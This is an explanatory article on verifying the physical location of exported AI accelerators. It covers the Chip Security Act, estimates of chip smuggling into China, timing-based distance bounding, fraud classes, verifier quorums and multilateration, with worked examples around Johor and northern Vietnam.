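# Verifying where an AI accelerator runs with distance bounds and a quorum of verifiers

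## What the regulator has to check, and what timing can show

Location verification means checking where an AI accelerator is after its maker has sold it. An accelerator is a chip built for training or running AI models, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) Nvidia sells for data centres. A regulator can send inspectors, ask the owner for records, or use timing. In a timing check, a server at a known place sends the accelerator a message, the accelerator signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves the accelerator is close to the server.

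The operator, meaning whoever physically controls the accelerator, is usually the party under suspicion. It owns the building, network cables and power supply, and can tamper with all of them. An adversary might also hack one of the regulator's servers or bribe the people who run it. A useful check has to withstand both kinds of attack.

### Why regulators want to know where accelerators are

The demand for location verification comes mainly from US export controls. The US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. It has since loosened some of them. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) discusses the decision to let China buy Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the company's Blackwell line.

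Export licences do little about a chip that changes hands after a legal sale. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who studied the problem with colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). American firms design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but the manufacturing happens outside the US, where American police have little reach. A chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it gets to a user, and each sale is a chance to divert it. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald described the usual route: a company in Malaysia or another third country imports the GPUs legally, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the company, which was only ever a shell, disappears. The Commerce Department's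 export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has "no reliable way" to know where chips go after the first export, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

Malaysia appears repeatedly in the evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of analyses by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. Smuggling would explain the gap, but the figures alone do not prove it. Bloomberg also reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centres in Malaysia, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, and that Nvidia could account for about 86,000 across Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has publicly established where the other 50,000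 are.

Estimates of the total are less certain than they look. Tavenner cites a figure of over 450,000 advanced AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. This is consistent with the median estimate of 466,000 in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which has a 90% confidence interval of 211,000 to 1,086,000. Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. The first used export-side evidence from indictments and press investigations, which covered about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, and scaled it up to account for undetected cases. The second multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by the volume each might handle.

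The export-side total depends heavily on the allowance for undetected cases. Epoch AI guesses that investigators catch between 10% and 80% of diverted chips, with a median of 25% based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Going from one end of that range to the other changes the total eightfold. An earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security, CNAS (2025), was also uncertain. CNAS found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but it called the data patchy and likely unreliable. If most of the documented allegations are true, the real number of diverted chips is at least in six figures, but it is hard to be more precise than that.

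Smuggling is no longer seriously disputed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. On 3 December 2026, he acknowledged to US senators that computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

If states agreed to limit large AI training runs, each would also want to know where the others keep their accelerators, and records made for export control could help. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) makes this point about the US bill described below. The politics would be harder than in export control, where the regulator picks its own servers and answers to one government. Under a treaty, the operator might itself be a state, and neither side would want to rely on servers that only the other controls.

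### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others sponsored a matching bill in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the House version in March 2026. In June Huizenga offered a version as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

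*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would require the Secretary of Commerce to report to Congress within 210 days of enactment, propose rules within 270 days and finish them within a year. By the same one-year deadline, the Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for data-centre accelerators exported to, or moved within, a foreign country. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" to a destination of concern, meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other that the Secretary names.

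Timing is only one of the permitted mechanisms. The others are:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic statements from a US-headquartered company, or another that the Secretary trusts, that all the chips are accounted for, provided the Secretary is satisfied that a US company making such a statement keeps continuous and secure control of them;
- anything else that the Secretary finds can show with "significant confidence" that no illegal diversion has happened.

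The timing option appears as "ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server". A landmark is an internet server at a known place.

The amendment also does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, a geofence (a device that stops the chip working outside a permitted area) or a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware. It does not cover chips inside the United States. Commerce may keep a record of each exported chip's location and user but does not have to. Rehman, writing as a lay reader of the bill, thinks it is a mistake to leave this optional.

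Two duties were also weakened between March and June. The committee's version required diversion checks "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June text requires them only so far as they match the Secretary's recommendations. The committee's version also required Commerce's final rule to include a duty to report failed checks. The June text makes that duty optional by changing "includes" to "may include".

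By July congressional backers were moving to add the Act and two other China measures to the defence bill, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). The House advanced its version of the bill on 22 July. On 3 December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott gave the last approval that the three measures needed, according to Faisal. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a Politico report that this was his first sign of support. As of 4 December congressional leaders had not released the final text, so the details above could still change. Industry groups doubt that the tracking is feasible, but Foster says Nvidia representatives privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*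 (2026).

If the law leaves the choice of method open, it matters which methods work. The CSET researchers compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and geolocation by timing passed all four tests.

Inspections are weaker if the operator knows when they are coming. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee cites an investigation by The Information, which found that smugglers who were told of an upcoming inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached the copies to other equipment. An inspector who relied on the labels would count the servers in China as present.

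### Why not GPS

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is unsuitable for verifying where an accelerator runs, for reasons that help explain why timing works better. A GPS receiver works out its own position from satellite signals. Transformer notes that these signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre, and they are also easy to fake.

An outdoor antenna would solve the first problem but not the second, because the antenna stands on the operator's roof. The operator can feed it counterfeit satellite signals, and a working receiver will then calculate the wrong position. Having the receiver sign the position does not help, because the signature proves only which receiver produced it. Fitting receivers to accelerators would also mean changing the hardware, which the June text does not direct Commerce to require.

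A timing check uses a clock on the regulator's side. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) considers this method much less precise than GPS but far harder to fake, and precise enough for export control.

### Timing a signed reply

Suppose a company buys accelerators and declares that they are in its data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The regulator rents a server in Singapore and picks one accelerator to check. The accelerator is the prover, because it has to prove where it is. The server is the verifier. The exchange goes like this:

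1. The verifier generates a random number, sends it to the prover as a challenge and starts its clock.
2. The prover signs the number with its device key and sends the signature back.
3. The verifier stops its clock and checks the signature.

The device key is a secret number held inside the chip, with a matching public key that anyone can use to check its signatures. It identifies a chip more reliably than a serial number, because an operator cannot copy it to another machine without breaking into the chip. Recent Nvidia GPUs already have such keys, according to Transformer, and timing-based location checks have been demonstrated on H100s. The same kind of key can sign an attestation, which is a statement from the hardware about its identity and the software it is running.

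The random number matters as much as the key, because an operator who could predict the challenge could have the chip in China sign the reply in advance, then send it from an ordinary computer in Singapore. With a fresh random number, nobody can produce the right signature until the challenge has reached the chip.

If the correct signature comes back after 2 milliseconds, the accelerator was at most 300 km away, because light covers about 600 km in that time and the signal had to go out and back. This upper limit is called a distance bound. The true distance is smaller, because signals in optical fibre travel slower than light in a vacuum and the chip needs time to sign, but the bound holds however long these delays are.

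Now suppose the accelerator is really in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore. The operator could use a computer in Johor as a relay, which accepts the challenge, forwards it to Shenzhen and passes back the answer. This cannot beat the check here, because even light needs 17 milliseconds to travel to Shenzhen and back. The delay makes the accelerator look further from Singapore than a chip in Johor would.

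The regulator learns much less from a slow reply. If the signature takes 40 milliseconds, the accelerator could be anywhere within 6,000 km of the verifier, a circle that contains Johor and nearly all of China. It might be in Shenzhen, or it might be in Johor, with the reply delayed by a congested network or by the operator. The verifier can't tell these cases apart, because anyone who controls the cable can add delay. Timing can show that an accelerator is near a verifier, since no signal travels faster than light, but it can never show that one is far away. Slow replies to a server in Shanghai therefore don't show whether the chip is in China.

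The burden of proof falls on the operator, because timing can't find a smuggled accelerator that doesn't respond. The regulator can keep a list of accelerators that should answer quickly and check which ones don't. The reporting clause in the June text likewise concerns mechanisms that "fail to confirm" that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern.

The check also assumes that the device key stays in the chip and that the chip stays in place between checks. The check locates the key, so if someone extracts it, the key and the chip can be in different countries. A reply shows where the chip was only during those 2 milliseconds. The operator could fly it elsewhere later that day, so the regulator has to keep repeating the check.

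### Four claims of different difficulty

A regulator might want to confirm that the accelerator in Johor is not in a restricted country, that it is in Malaysia, that it is at the declared data centre, or that it is running the declared workload.

On paper, the easiest claim to confirm is that the accelerator is outside China, which is the claim the Chip Security Act is about. The regulator only needs a distance bound whose circle touches no restricted territory. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 km from Johor, so a bound of 300 km around Singapore easily rules out China. The margin depends on which countries are restricted. The US arms-embargo list has long included Myanmar, whose southern tip is only about 1,100 km away and would be even closer to a data centre in northern Malaysia.

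Confirming that the accelerator is in Malaysia takes more work. A circle of 300 km around Singapore covers the southern end of the Malay Peninsula, all of Singapore and a good deal of Indonesia. The regulator would need the circle, or the overlap of several circles, to fit inside Malaysia's borders. That is hard near Johor's main city, which is separated from Singapore by a strait about a kilometre wide. The difficulty depends on where the site is as much as on the equipment, and a site in the middle of a large country would be much easier to confirm.

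Checking that a chip is at its declared site is harder still. Two data centres in the same business park can be 300 metres apart, a round trip that takes light 2 microseconds. Ordinary network equipment adds far more delay than that, so reply times measured by an internet server in another city cannot show which of the two buildings a reply came from. The regulator therefore needs a verifier on the site or an inspector who goes there. Commerce's optional record of each chip's location would have the same problem if it had to identify the building.

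Timing can't show what workload a chip is running. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, a critique of the bill in Tech Policy Press, gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be running regional cloud services for a US company or working in a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Its location would be the same in both cases. This is a fair objection to relying on location alone for enforcement, but a weaker one to the Act, which aims at physical smuggling. Epoch AI points out that US rules generally allow Chinese customers to use accelerators in foreign data centres, subject to some restrictions. Congress is moving to narrow that allowance through another of the three bills, the AI Overwatch Act, and if it does, regulators will care more about users and workloads. They need attestation to learn about either, and attestation has its own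 limits.

### When a verifier lies

The speed of light limits how soon a reply can reach a verifier, but the verifier can still report a false time. If the smuggler in the running example bribes whoever runs the Singapore server, that server can report that a chip in Shenzhen replied in 2 milliseconds. Computer scientists call a machine Byzantine when an adversary controls it and it may report anything, including different things to different people.

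The usual defence is to have several verifiers and accept a location only when a required number of them, called the quorum, endorse it. Suppose the regulator has three servers, in Singapore, Kuala Lumpur and the Indonesian city of Batam, each close enough to Johor to rule out China by its own measurement. Let n be the number of verifiers and f the largest number the regulator assumes to be Byzantine. Here n = 3 and f = 1.

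If one of the three servers lies, a quorum of one lets it get the Shenzhen chip accepted on its own. With a quorum of three, it can block an honest company in Johor indefinitely by withholding its endorsement. A quorum of two prevents both problems. Any two endorsements include at least one from an honest server, which could not have received a quick reply from Shenzhen, and the two honest servers can approve a chip in Johor without the third. Safety means that no false location gets accepted, and availability means that a true location can always get accepted.

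Both depend on f really being one. If the regulator rented all three servers through the same cloud account, an attacker could compromise all of them with one stolen password.

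## Measuring how far away one accelerator can be

Before the three servers around Johor can endorse a location, each has to measure its own distance bound. Cryptographers have worked on such measurements since the early 1990s, mostly for contactless cards. Hancke and Kuhn (2005), in *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol*, describe the attack they wanted to stop. A thief holds one radio near a card in someone's pocket and another near a card reader, and relays messages between them. The reader reports that the card is present when it is far away. Timing the replies exposes this relay, just as it exposes one between Johor and Shenzhen.

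### Timing one bit at a time

A signature takes time to compute, and a verifier that doesn't know how much time can't separate computing from travelling. Brands and Chaum (1994), in *Distance-Bounding Protocols*, dealt with this by moving the slow cryptography out of the timed part. One version of their protocol, which they presented in 1993, is for provers that might themselves cheat. As Hancke and Kuhn summarise it, the exchange goes like this:

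1. The prover picks k random bits and sends the verifier a commitment to them, such as a cryptographic hash. The commitment fixes the bits without revealing them.
2. The verifier sends k random challenge bits, one at a time. The prover compares each one with its own secret bit for that round and immediately replies 0 if they match or 1 if they differ. The verifier times every round.
3. The prover reveals its secret bits and signs a record of the challenges and replies.

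The verifier accepts only if everything is consistent and every reply arrived in time.

Single-bit replies keep the processing time very short, because comparing two bits takes only a few logic gates. Because the challenges are random, a prover that replies before the challenge arrives has to guess, and it will be right half the time. Its chance of getting through k rounds is (1/2)^k, or about one in a million for 20 rounds.

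Without the commitment, a distant prover could send random bits early, wait to see the challenges, and then claim whatever secret bits made its replies look right. The signature is necessary because the quick replies don't identify their sender, and any computer near the verifier could have sent them. It also catches a relay that collects the real prover's replies ahead of time. Such a relay has to send the prover guessed challenges, which the prover then signs, and all k guesses match the real challenges with probability (1/2)^k.

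Hancke and Kuhn simplified the exchange for radio tags with very little computing power. Their version has no commitment or final signature. The prover and verifier share a secret key, and both combine it with a fresh random number from the verifier to compute two lists of k bits. In each round, the challenge bit selects one of the lists, and the prover sends the next bit from that list and deletes the bit at the same position in the other. The prover finishes all the cryptography before the clock starts, so the timed part is only a lookup.

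This gives a guesser better odds. An attacker can query the prover early with a guessed challenge. The guess is right half the time, and then the attacker gets the correct bit. If it's wrong, the attacker can no longer get the correct bit, but a random reply still has an even chance of matching it. The attacker therefore succeeds with probability 3/4 in each round and (3/4)^k over k rounds, so it takes about 48 rounds instead of 20 to reduce the chance of success to one in a million. A distant prover that replies early without help has the same odds, because its two lists agree in about half the rounds, and in those rounds it doesn't need to see the challenge.

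The attacker might also run the prover twice on the same random number, with opposite challenges, to collect both lists. Hancke and Kuhn suggest either limiting how fast anyone can drive the tag's clock or having the prover contribute a fresh number to each run, which changes the lists every time.

The shared key in Hancke and Kuhn's protocol would suit a quorum poorly. If the servers in Singapore, Kuala Lumpur and Batam all held the same key, a compromised server could impersonate the accelerator to the other two. Hancke and Kuhn also state that their protocol proves nothing to anyone who doesn't trust the verifier. If the accelerator signed with a private key instead, the servers couldn't impersonate it, but outsiders would still have to trust the time each server reports.

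### Who is cheating

The literature divides attacks into four classes:

- In distance fraud, a dishonest prover makes itself look closer than it is, without any help.
- In mafia fraud, an intruder relays messages between the verifier and an honest prover, like the thief with two radios.
- In terrorist fraud, a dishonest prover helps an accomplice near the verifier to pass the check in its name. *Distance-Bounding Proof of Knowledge to Avoid Real-Time Attacks* assumes that the prover never discloses its private key, even to the accomplice.
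- In distance hijacking, a dishonest prover far away exploits an honest one near the verifier, for example by letting it handle the timed exchange and then signing the record in its place.

These definitions treat a prover and its owner as one party, but an accelerator is separate from its operator. The operator may be dishonest, while the chip should behave as its maker designed it unless the operator extracts the key or changes the firmware. The smuggler in Johor is therefore closest to the intruder in mafia fraud, with an honest chip at the other end of the relay. Timing defeats this attack if the regulator converts time to distance at the speed of light and doesn't subtract too much for processing.

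Requiring the chip to sign a fresh challenge mostly prevents distance fraud, but the operator can still try to make the chip return its signature faster than the regulator expects.

Terrorist fraud is harder to rule out. A distant prover can send its secret bits, or its two lists, to an accomplice beside the verifier, who then answers correctly at short range. Hancke and Kuhn say that Brands and Chaum's protocol doesn't prevent this and that their own isn't meant to. *Distance-Bounding Proof of Knowledge* proposes linking the private key to the secret bits so that sharing the bits would give away the key. Someone with a valuable key then has a reason not to share them.

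That deterrent fails here, since a smuggler would want a copy of the accelerator's key in Johor. So the protection has to come from the chip, which must never release anything that lets another machine answer for it. A signed ping meets this requirement well because the reply depends on the whole challenge, so the only useful thing to send that machine in advance is the device key.

Distance hijacking is a realistic threat if an operator has some legal accelerators in Johor and some smuggled ones in Shenzhen. The operator could have a legal chip send the timed replies while a smuggled chip separately proves its identity. To prevent this, the protocol has to tie each timed reply to the key of the accelerator the regulator asked about.

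### From a time to a distance

Let T be the round-trip time and p the time the prover spends processing the challenge. The rest of T is travel, out and back. If nothing can travel faster than v, the distance d to the prover satisfies:

d ≤ v × (T − p) / 2

Light covers 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in optical fibre, which gives these limits:

| T − p | At light speed in a vacuum | At light speed in fibre |
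|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 150 km | about 100 km |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | about 1,000 km |

The fibre figures better reflect internet traffic. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip company Rambus says that a ping travels at about two-thirds of the speed of light and takes about 20 milliseconds to cross the United States. That is one way, so a round trip takes about 40 milliseconds.

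For security, though, v has to be the fastest speed a cheat could use. Hancke and Kuhn reject ultrasound for this reason. Sound is about a million times slower than light, which makes short distances easy to measure, but an attacker could send the message by radio and save enough time to appear closer than it is. A regulator who uses the speed of light in a vacuum doesn't have to worry about which cable or radio link the operator uses.

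The formula also gives a valid upper limit on distance when the network is faster in one direction than the other. Each leg is at least d long, so the round trip takes at least 2d/v however the delay is divided between the legs. IAPS warns that halving the round-trip time to estimate a one-way delay, by contrast, assumes a symmetric network.

The verifier can easily reduce the effect of congestion by repeating the measurement. Every correct reply gives a valid upper limit on the distance, so the verifier can keep the smallest. IAPS suggests about 20 pings in a row.

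Processing time is a more serious problem. The safe choice is to set p to zero, as in the 2-millisecond example from Singapore, but this loosens the bound. If signing takes 5 milliseconds, the limit is 750 km larger than necessary.

A regulator might remove those 750 km from the distance bound by subtracting 5 milliseconds from every measurement. But if the operator finds a way to get a signature in 4 milliseconds, the regulator is subtracting 1 millisecond too much, and an accelerator up to 150 km outside the calculated circle can pass. The right value of p is therefore the shortest time in which anyone could make the chip sign. This is harder to establish than the average on a test bench, because the operator controls the power and cooling, and perhaps the clock speed.

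The verifier can't reliably measure p from a distance. It could subtract the response time of an ordinary ping, which needs no signature, from that of a signed one, but the operator's equipment answers the ordinary ping and can delay the reply or send it from somewhere else.

### What changes with an accelerator

Hancke and Kuhn expected a cheap tag to need several milliseconds for its cryptography, while their timed exchange could tolerate a variation of only tens of nanoseconds. Each nanosecond of round-trip time corresponds to 15 cm of distance. They also warned that ordinary communication software makes a message's arrival time less precise, for example through error correction and retransmission. Hancke (2010) later added more broadly that delay in conventional channels can hide an attack.

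A signed ping has all these weaknesses. Today's accelerators have no dedicated circuit for rapid single-bit exchange, so the timed part includes computing the whole signature, and the messages pass through ordinary network equipment. Several milliseconds of uncertainty would make a door lock useless. The method is usable here only because a regulator who wants to know whether a chip is in Malaysia or China needs a much less precise location and can tolerate that uncertainty.

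A full attestation takes too long to give even a rough limit on distance. *Confidential Compute Attestation*, a guide from the cloud provider io.net, puts GPU verification at about 30 seconds. Much of that may be software and calls to online services, and the chip's own signing time could be a small part of it. But a verifier that timed the whole process without subtracting any processing time would get a limit of 4.5 million km, more than ten times the distance to the Moon.

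A similar difficulty arises in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026), which proposes recognising a GPU not by a stored key but by tiny manufacturing differences that show up when it runs a special program. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds on an Nvidia H200. Tee and Happel point out that an operator could hide extra travel time in the normal variation of the program's running time, or gain time by running it faster. Cutting the running time by just 1% would save 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal at light speed to travel 4,350 km and back, which is farther than from Singapore to Shenzhen.

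The obvious solution is to do the attestation first, without timing it, and use it to certify a temporary key that signs short, fast replies. According to IAPS, most AI accelerators can't run the verification protocol themselves, so the server's CPU runs it for them. IAPS wants the CPU only to pass on messages that the accelerator has signed. If the CPU holds the temporary key, it can produce the timed replies alone. The verifier has then measured the distance to the CPU, and the accelerator could be elsewhere. Newer designs that package the CPU and GPU together make the two harder to separate.

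Firmware might also compute the answers before timing begins, an idea from Hancke and Kuhn. Even if the lookup ran in software and its timing varied by 100 microseconds, the error would be only 15 km. But an accomplice near the verifier could use the precomputed answers to respond in the chip's place, so the chip would have to keep them secret from an operator who controls everything around it.

Either the chip or the landmark can time the exchange. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025) describes a version in which the chip pings a dozen or more landmarks and calculates its location from the delays. Best explains that the operator of a private data centre can imitate the landmarks' addresses on its own network, so that the chip wrongly calculates that it is 5 milliseconds from a Google server. He proposes that the chip authenticate the replies it receives. Even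 then, the measurement depends on a clock in the operator's building, which is a reason to let the landmark do the timing.

### The H100 prototype

A small team has built a working version for Nvidia's H100. The work took a few weeks and used only off-the-shelf software, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. The team relied on the chip's confidential-computing features, which let hardware prove its identity and shield software from the machine's owner. Transformer reports that the team used Google's Cloud Run service for the landmarks, so it did not need to build its own server network.

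Neither account gives the round-trip times the team measured or the time the H100 took to sign. The prototype is good evidence that existing chips can take part in a location check over the public internet, but much weaker evidence of how tight the resulting bound would be or how the system would cope with an operator trying to defeat it. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, call the prototype a rudimentary version of the approach.

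Nvidia has since developed its own location software. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reports that customers can choose to install it and that it infers a chip's location from delays in communicating with Nvidia's servers, with accuracy comparable to other internet-based services. Avellar and Grunewald say it will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips.

### Learning from observed delays

Internet traffic rarely follows a straight line. In Microsoft's latency figures for mid-2024, the typical round trip between its cloud regions in Seoul and Busan, South Korea, took 10 milliseconds. The cities are roughly 325 km apart, so a round trip through straight fibre would take about 3 milliseconds. At the speed of light in a vacuum, a 10-millisecond round trip shows only that the other end is within 1,500 km. A circle with that radius around Seoul includes all of North Korea and a large part of China.

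Regulators could get a tighter limit by measuring how long internet traffic takes to cover known distances. Bamba Gueye and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2004, called constraint-based geolocation. Each landmark pings the other landmarks, whose positions are known, and plots delay against distance. It then fits a straight line just below all the points, which represents the fastest routes observed. When a reply arrives from an unknown location, the landmark uses the line to convert the delay into the greatest plausible distance.

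Suppose the fastest routes from a landmark cover 70 km for each millisecond of round-trip time. A reply after 10 milliseconds then limits the distance to 700 km instead of 1,500 km, and the circle covers less than a quarter of the area.

Later methods draw the line differently, which affects whether the result is an upper limit on distance. *GeoFINDR* (2025) describes an approach called Constraint-Based Data Geolocation, which fits a linear regression to the pings between landmarks. The line runs through the middle of the points, so many of the known machines are further away than it predicts, and the result is a reasonable estimate but not an upper limit. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), by Peiyao Sheng and colleagues, also learns the relation between delay and distance from trusted landmarks before locating anything. IAPS recommends a calibration based on this work, using a curve with about 95% of the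 observations below it, so about one observation in twenty was further away than the curve allows even with nobody cheating.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes another option. Each landmark uses its past delays to estimate the probability of different locations, and the system returns the most likely location given all the landmarks. This is useful for finding an ordinary web server, but an export regulator needs to know whether the chip could possibly be in China.

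Any calibrated limit fails if the operator has a faster route than the ones measured during calibration, because a distant accelerator will then look closer than it is. IAPS thinks that such an attack would take significant resources and specialised knowledge, and that secondary checks might reveal it. That is some reassurance if the operator is a shell company in Malaysia, but much less under a treaty, where the operator could be a state with its own telecommunications network. The light-speed limit doesn't have this weakness, so I would use the light-speed figure as proof and the calibrated figure only to decide which sites deserve a closer look.

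### Malaysia and northern Vietnam

How much these errors matter depends on how far the site is from the border. Let D be the distance in kilometres from the site to the nearest restricted territory, and x the distance from the verifier to the site, with the verifier on the side away from the border. To rule out the restricted territory at light speed, the reply has to arrive within (D + x)/150 milliseconds. The signal of an honest operator needs x/100 milliseconds to go out and back through straight fibre. The difference is the time left over for signing, network equipment and detours:

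spare time = D/150 − x/300 milliseconds

Johor is about 1,950 km from Hainan. The second site in the table is in northern Vietnam, 150 km from the Chinese border.

| Distance from verifier to site | Spare time, Johor | Spare time, northern Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 13 ms | 1 ms |
| 100 km | 12.7 ms | 0.7 ms |
| 300 km | 12 ms | none |

In Johor the regulator can be cautious by using the speed of light in a vacuum and subtracting nothing for processing, and still accept a chip that takes 5 milliseconds to sign and has a mediocre connection. If it subtracted a millisecond too much, the 150 km error would be small compared with the distance to Hainan. Restricting Myanmar as well would cut the spare time to about 7 milliseconds, which is still workable.

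In northern Vietnam, one millisecond of delay uses up the whole margin. If the cable is one and a half times as long as the straight line, the spare time runs out when the verifier is 120 km away instead of 300 km. A verifier on the side of the site nearer the border leaves even less spare time, under 0.2 milliseconds at 50 km. IAPS also warns that internet providers in regions with less developed infrastructure may send domestic traffic through another country. If traffic between two Vietnamese networks went through Singapore, the round trip would take more than 40 milliseconds and the bound would be useless.

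Moving the verifier closer reduces only the error that comes from the network. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for building tamper-resistant verification hardware into AI systems, notes that a trusted landmark very close to the device can potentially locate it with high precision. But if the chip takes 3 milliseconds to sign, even a landmark in the same room can show only that the chip is within 450 km, unless it subtracts the signing time. If it subtracts 3 milliseconds and the operator can get the signature in 2, the chip could be 150 km away, at the Chinese border. The landmark would also stand in the operator's building, so the regulator would need to be sure that nobody had moved it.

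For sites near borders, IAPS suggests adding satellite positioning with authenticated signals, such as those from Europe's Galileo system. Authentication makes the signals hard to forge, but the operator could still receive genuine ones through an antenna in Vietnam and relay them to a receiver in China. A future accelerator with a fast-reply circuit like Hancke and Kuhn's could reduce the processing error to a few metres. Until such chips exist, a regulator who can't determine the signing time to within a fraction of a millisecond will need to send an inspector to the Vietnamese site.

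## Combining distance limits into a position

A single distance bound places an accelerator somewhere in a disc around the verifier. If several verifiers time the same accelerator, each has its own disc, and the accelerator must be where all the discs overlap. We assume for now that every verifier is honest and only the operator cheats.

In the Johor example, a 2-millisecond reply to the Singapore server gives a disc of radius 300 km. A 3-millisecond reply to the Kuala Lumpur server would add a disc of radius 450 km. The second disc excludes the south-eastern part of the first, an area of mostly sea and small Indonesian islands.

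Delaying a reply to a verifier only makes that verifier's disc larger, so the operator can't use delay to push the true location out of the overlap. To rule out China, the regulator only has to check that the overlap doesn't touch Chinese territory. This check works however the verifiers are arranged.

Sometimes the discs don't overlap. If servers in Singapore and Dubai both got a correct reply within 2 milliseconds at about the same time, no single chip could have sent both, so the device key would have to exist in at least two places. A careful cheat would avoid this by delaying the replies enough to make the discs overlap.

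### Why the verifiers should surround the site

Confirming that an accelerator is at its declared site takes more than ruling out a country. The regulator might use multilateration, which calculates the point that best fits all the measured distances, but the operator can move that point by lengthening any of the distances.

Čapkun and Hubaux, in *Secure positioning of wireless devices with application to sensor networks* (2005), proposed a way to tell when such a point is trustworthy, which they call verifiable multilateration. The fuller version in *Secure Positioning in Wireless Networks* (2006) goes like this:

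1. At least three verifiers each measure a distance bound to the prover.
2. A central authority calculates the point that best fits the bounds.
3. The authority checks that the distance from this point to each verifier matches the measured bound, within a fixed tolerance.
4. It also checks that the point is inside a triangle formed by three of the verifiers. If either check fails, it rejects the position.

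An example shows why the triangle matters. Verifiers are at A = (0, 0), B = (400, 0) and C = (200, 300), with coordinates in kilometres. The accelerator is at (200, 100), but its operator wants it to appear somewhere else.

| Location | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True location (200, 100) | 224 km | 224 km | 200 km |
| False location inside the triangle (300, 50) | 304 km | 112 km | 269 km |
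| False location outside the triangle (200, −150) | 250 km | 250 km | 450 km |

To make the accelerator appear to be at (300, 50), the operator can delay replies to add 80 km to the measured distance from A and 69 km to the measured distance from C. But it would also have to halve the measured distance from B. That would require a reply in 0.75 milliseconds, and light takes 1.49 milliseconds to travel from B to the accelerator and back.

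The same problem arises for every false location inside the triangle. A line drawn midway between the true and false locations, at right angles to the segment joining them, separates the points closer to one from the points closer to the other. At least one verifier must be on the false location's side, because otherwise the whole triangle, including the false location, would be on the true location's side or on the line. That verifier is closer to the false location than to the true one, so the operator would have to shorten the distance it measures.

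This proof doesn't require the true location to be inside the triangle, so an accelerator outside it can't appear to be inside either. Čapkun and Hubaux state both results and add that they also hold when the device is honest and someone else delays its signals, as an accelerator's operator would.

The proof fails when the false location is outside the triangle. The point (200, −150) is farther from every verifier than the accelerator is, so the operator only needs to delay the replies to A and B by 0.18 milliseconds and the reply to C by 1.67 milliseconds. The three bounds then exactly match that point, which is 250 km south of the accelerator.

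When the bounds exactly match a point inside the triangle, the three discs meet only at that point. The bounds for (200, −150) instead give discs that overlap in a lens 300 km long and 100 km wide, which contains the true location. A regulator is fooled only if they look at the best-fitting point instead of the whole lens. Similarly, Mumtaz and Singh (2025) say in *TRICK*, a proposal for securing satellite navigation, that when a measured position is outside the area enclosed by the verifiers, the receiver can't tell whether the cause is the geometry or an attack.

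### Coasts and borders

Sites on a coast or border are the most likely to be outside every triangle. Čapkun and Hubaux found in simulations of sensor networks that devices near the edge often had no triangle around them, and they recommended placing verifiers along the boundary.

If all the verifiers are inland, an operator could move accelerators inland from a declared coastal site and add enough delay to make them still appear to be on the coast. The regulator would need another verifier across the water to detect this. The three servers in the Johor example have this weakness, because Singapore, Kuala Lumpur and Batam are almost in a straight line and nearly all of Johor is outside the thin triangle between them. Servers in Pekanbaru on Sumatra, Kuantan on Malaysia's east coast and Pontianak on Borneo would surround Johor.

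For a chip in northern Vietnam, the obvious place for another verifier would be China, where a US regulator couldn't trust it. Verifiers well to the south can still help rule out China as the chip's location, because a chip in China that claims to be in Vietnam would have to appear closer to them than it is, which it can't do.

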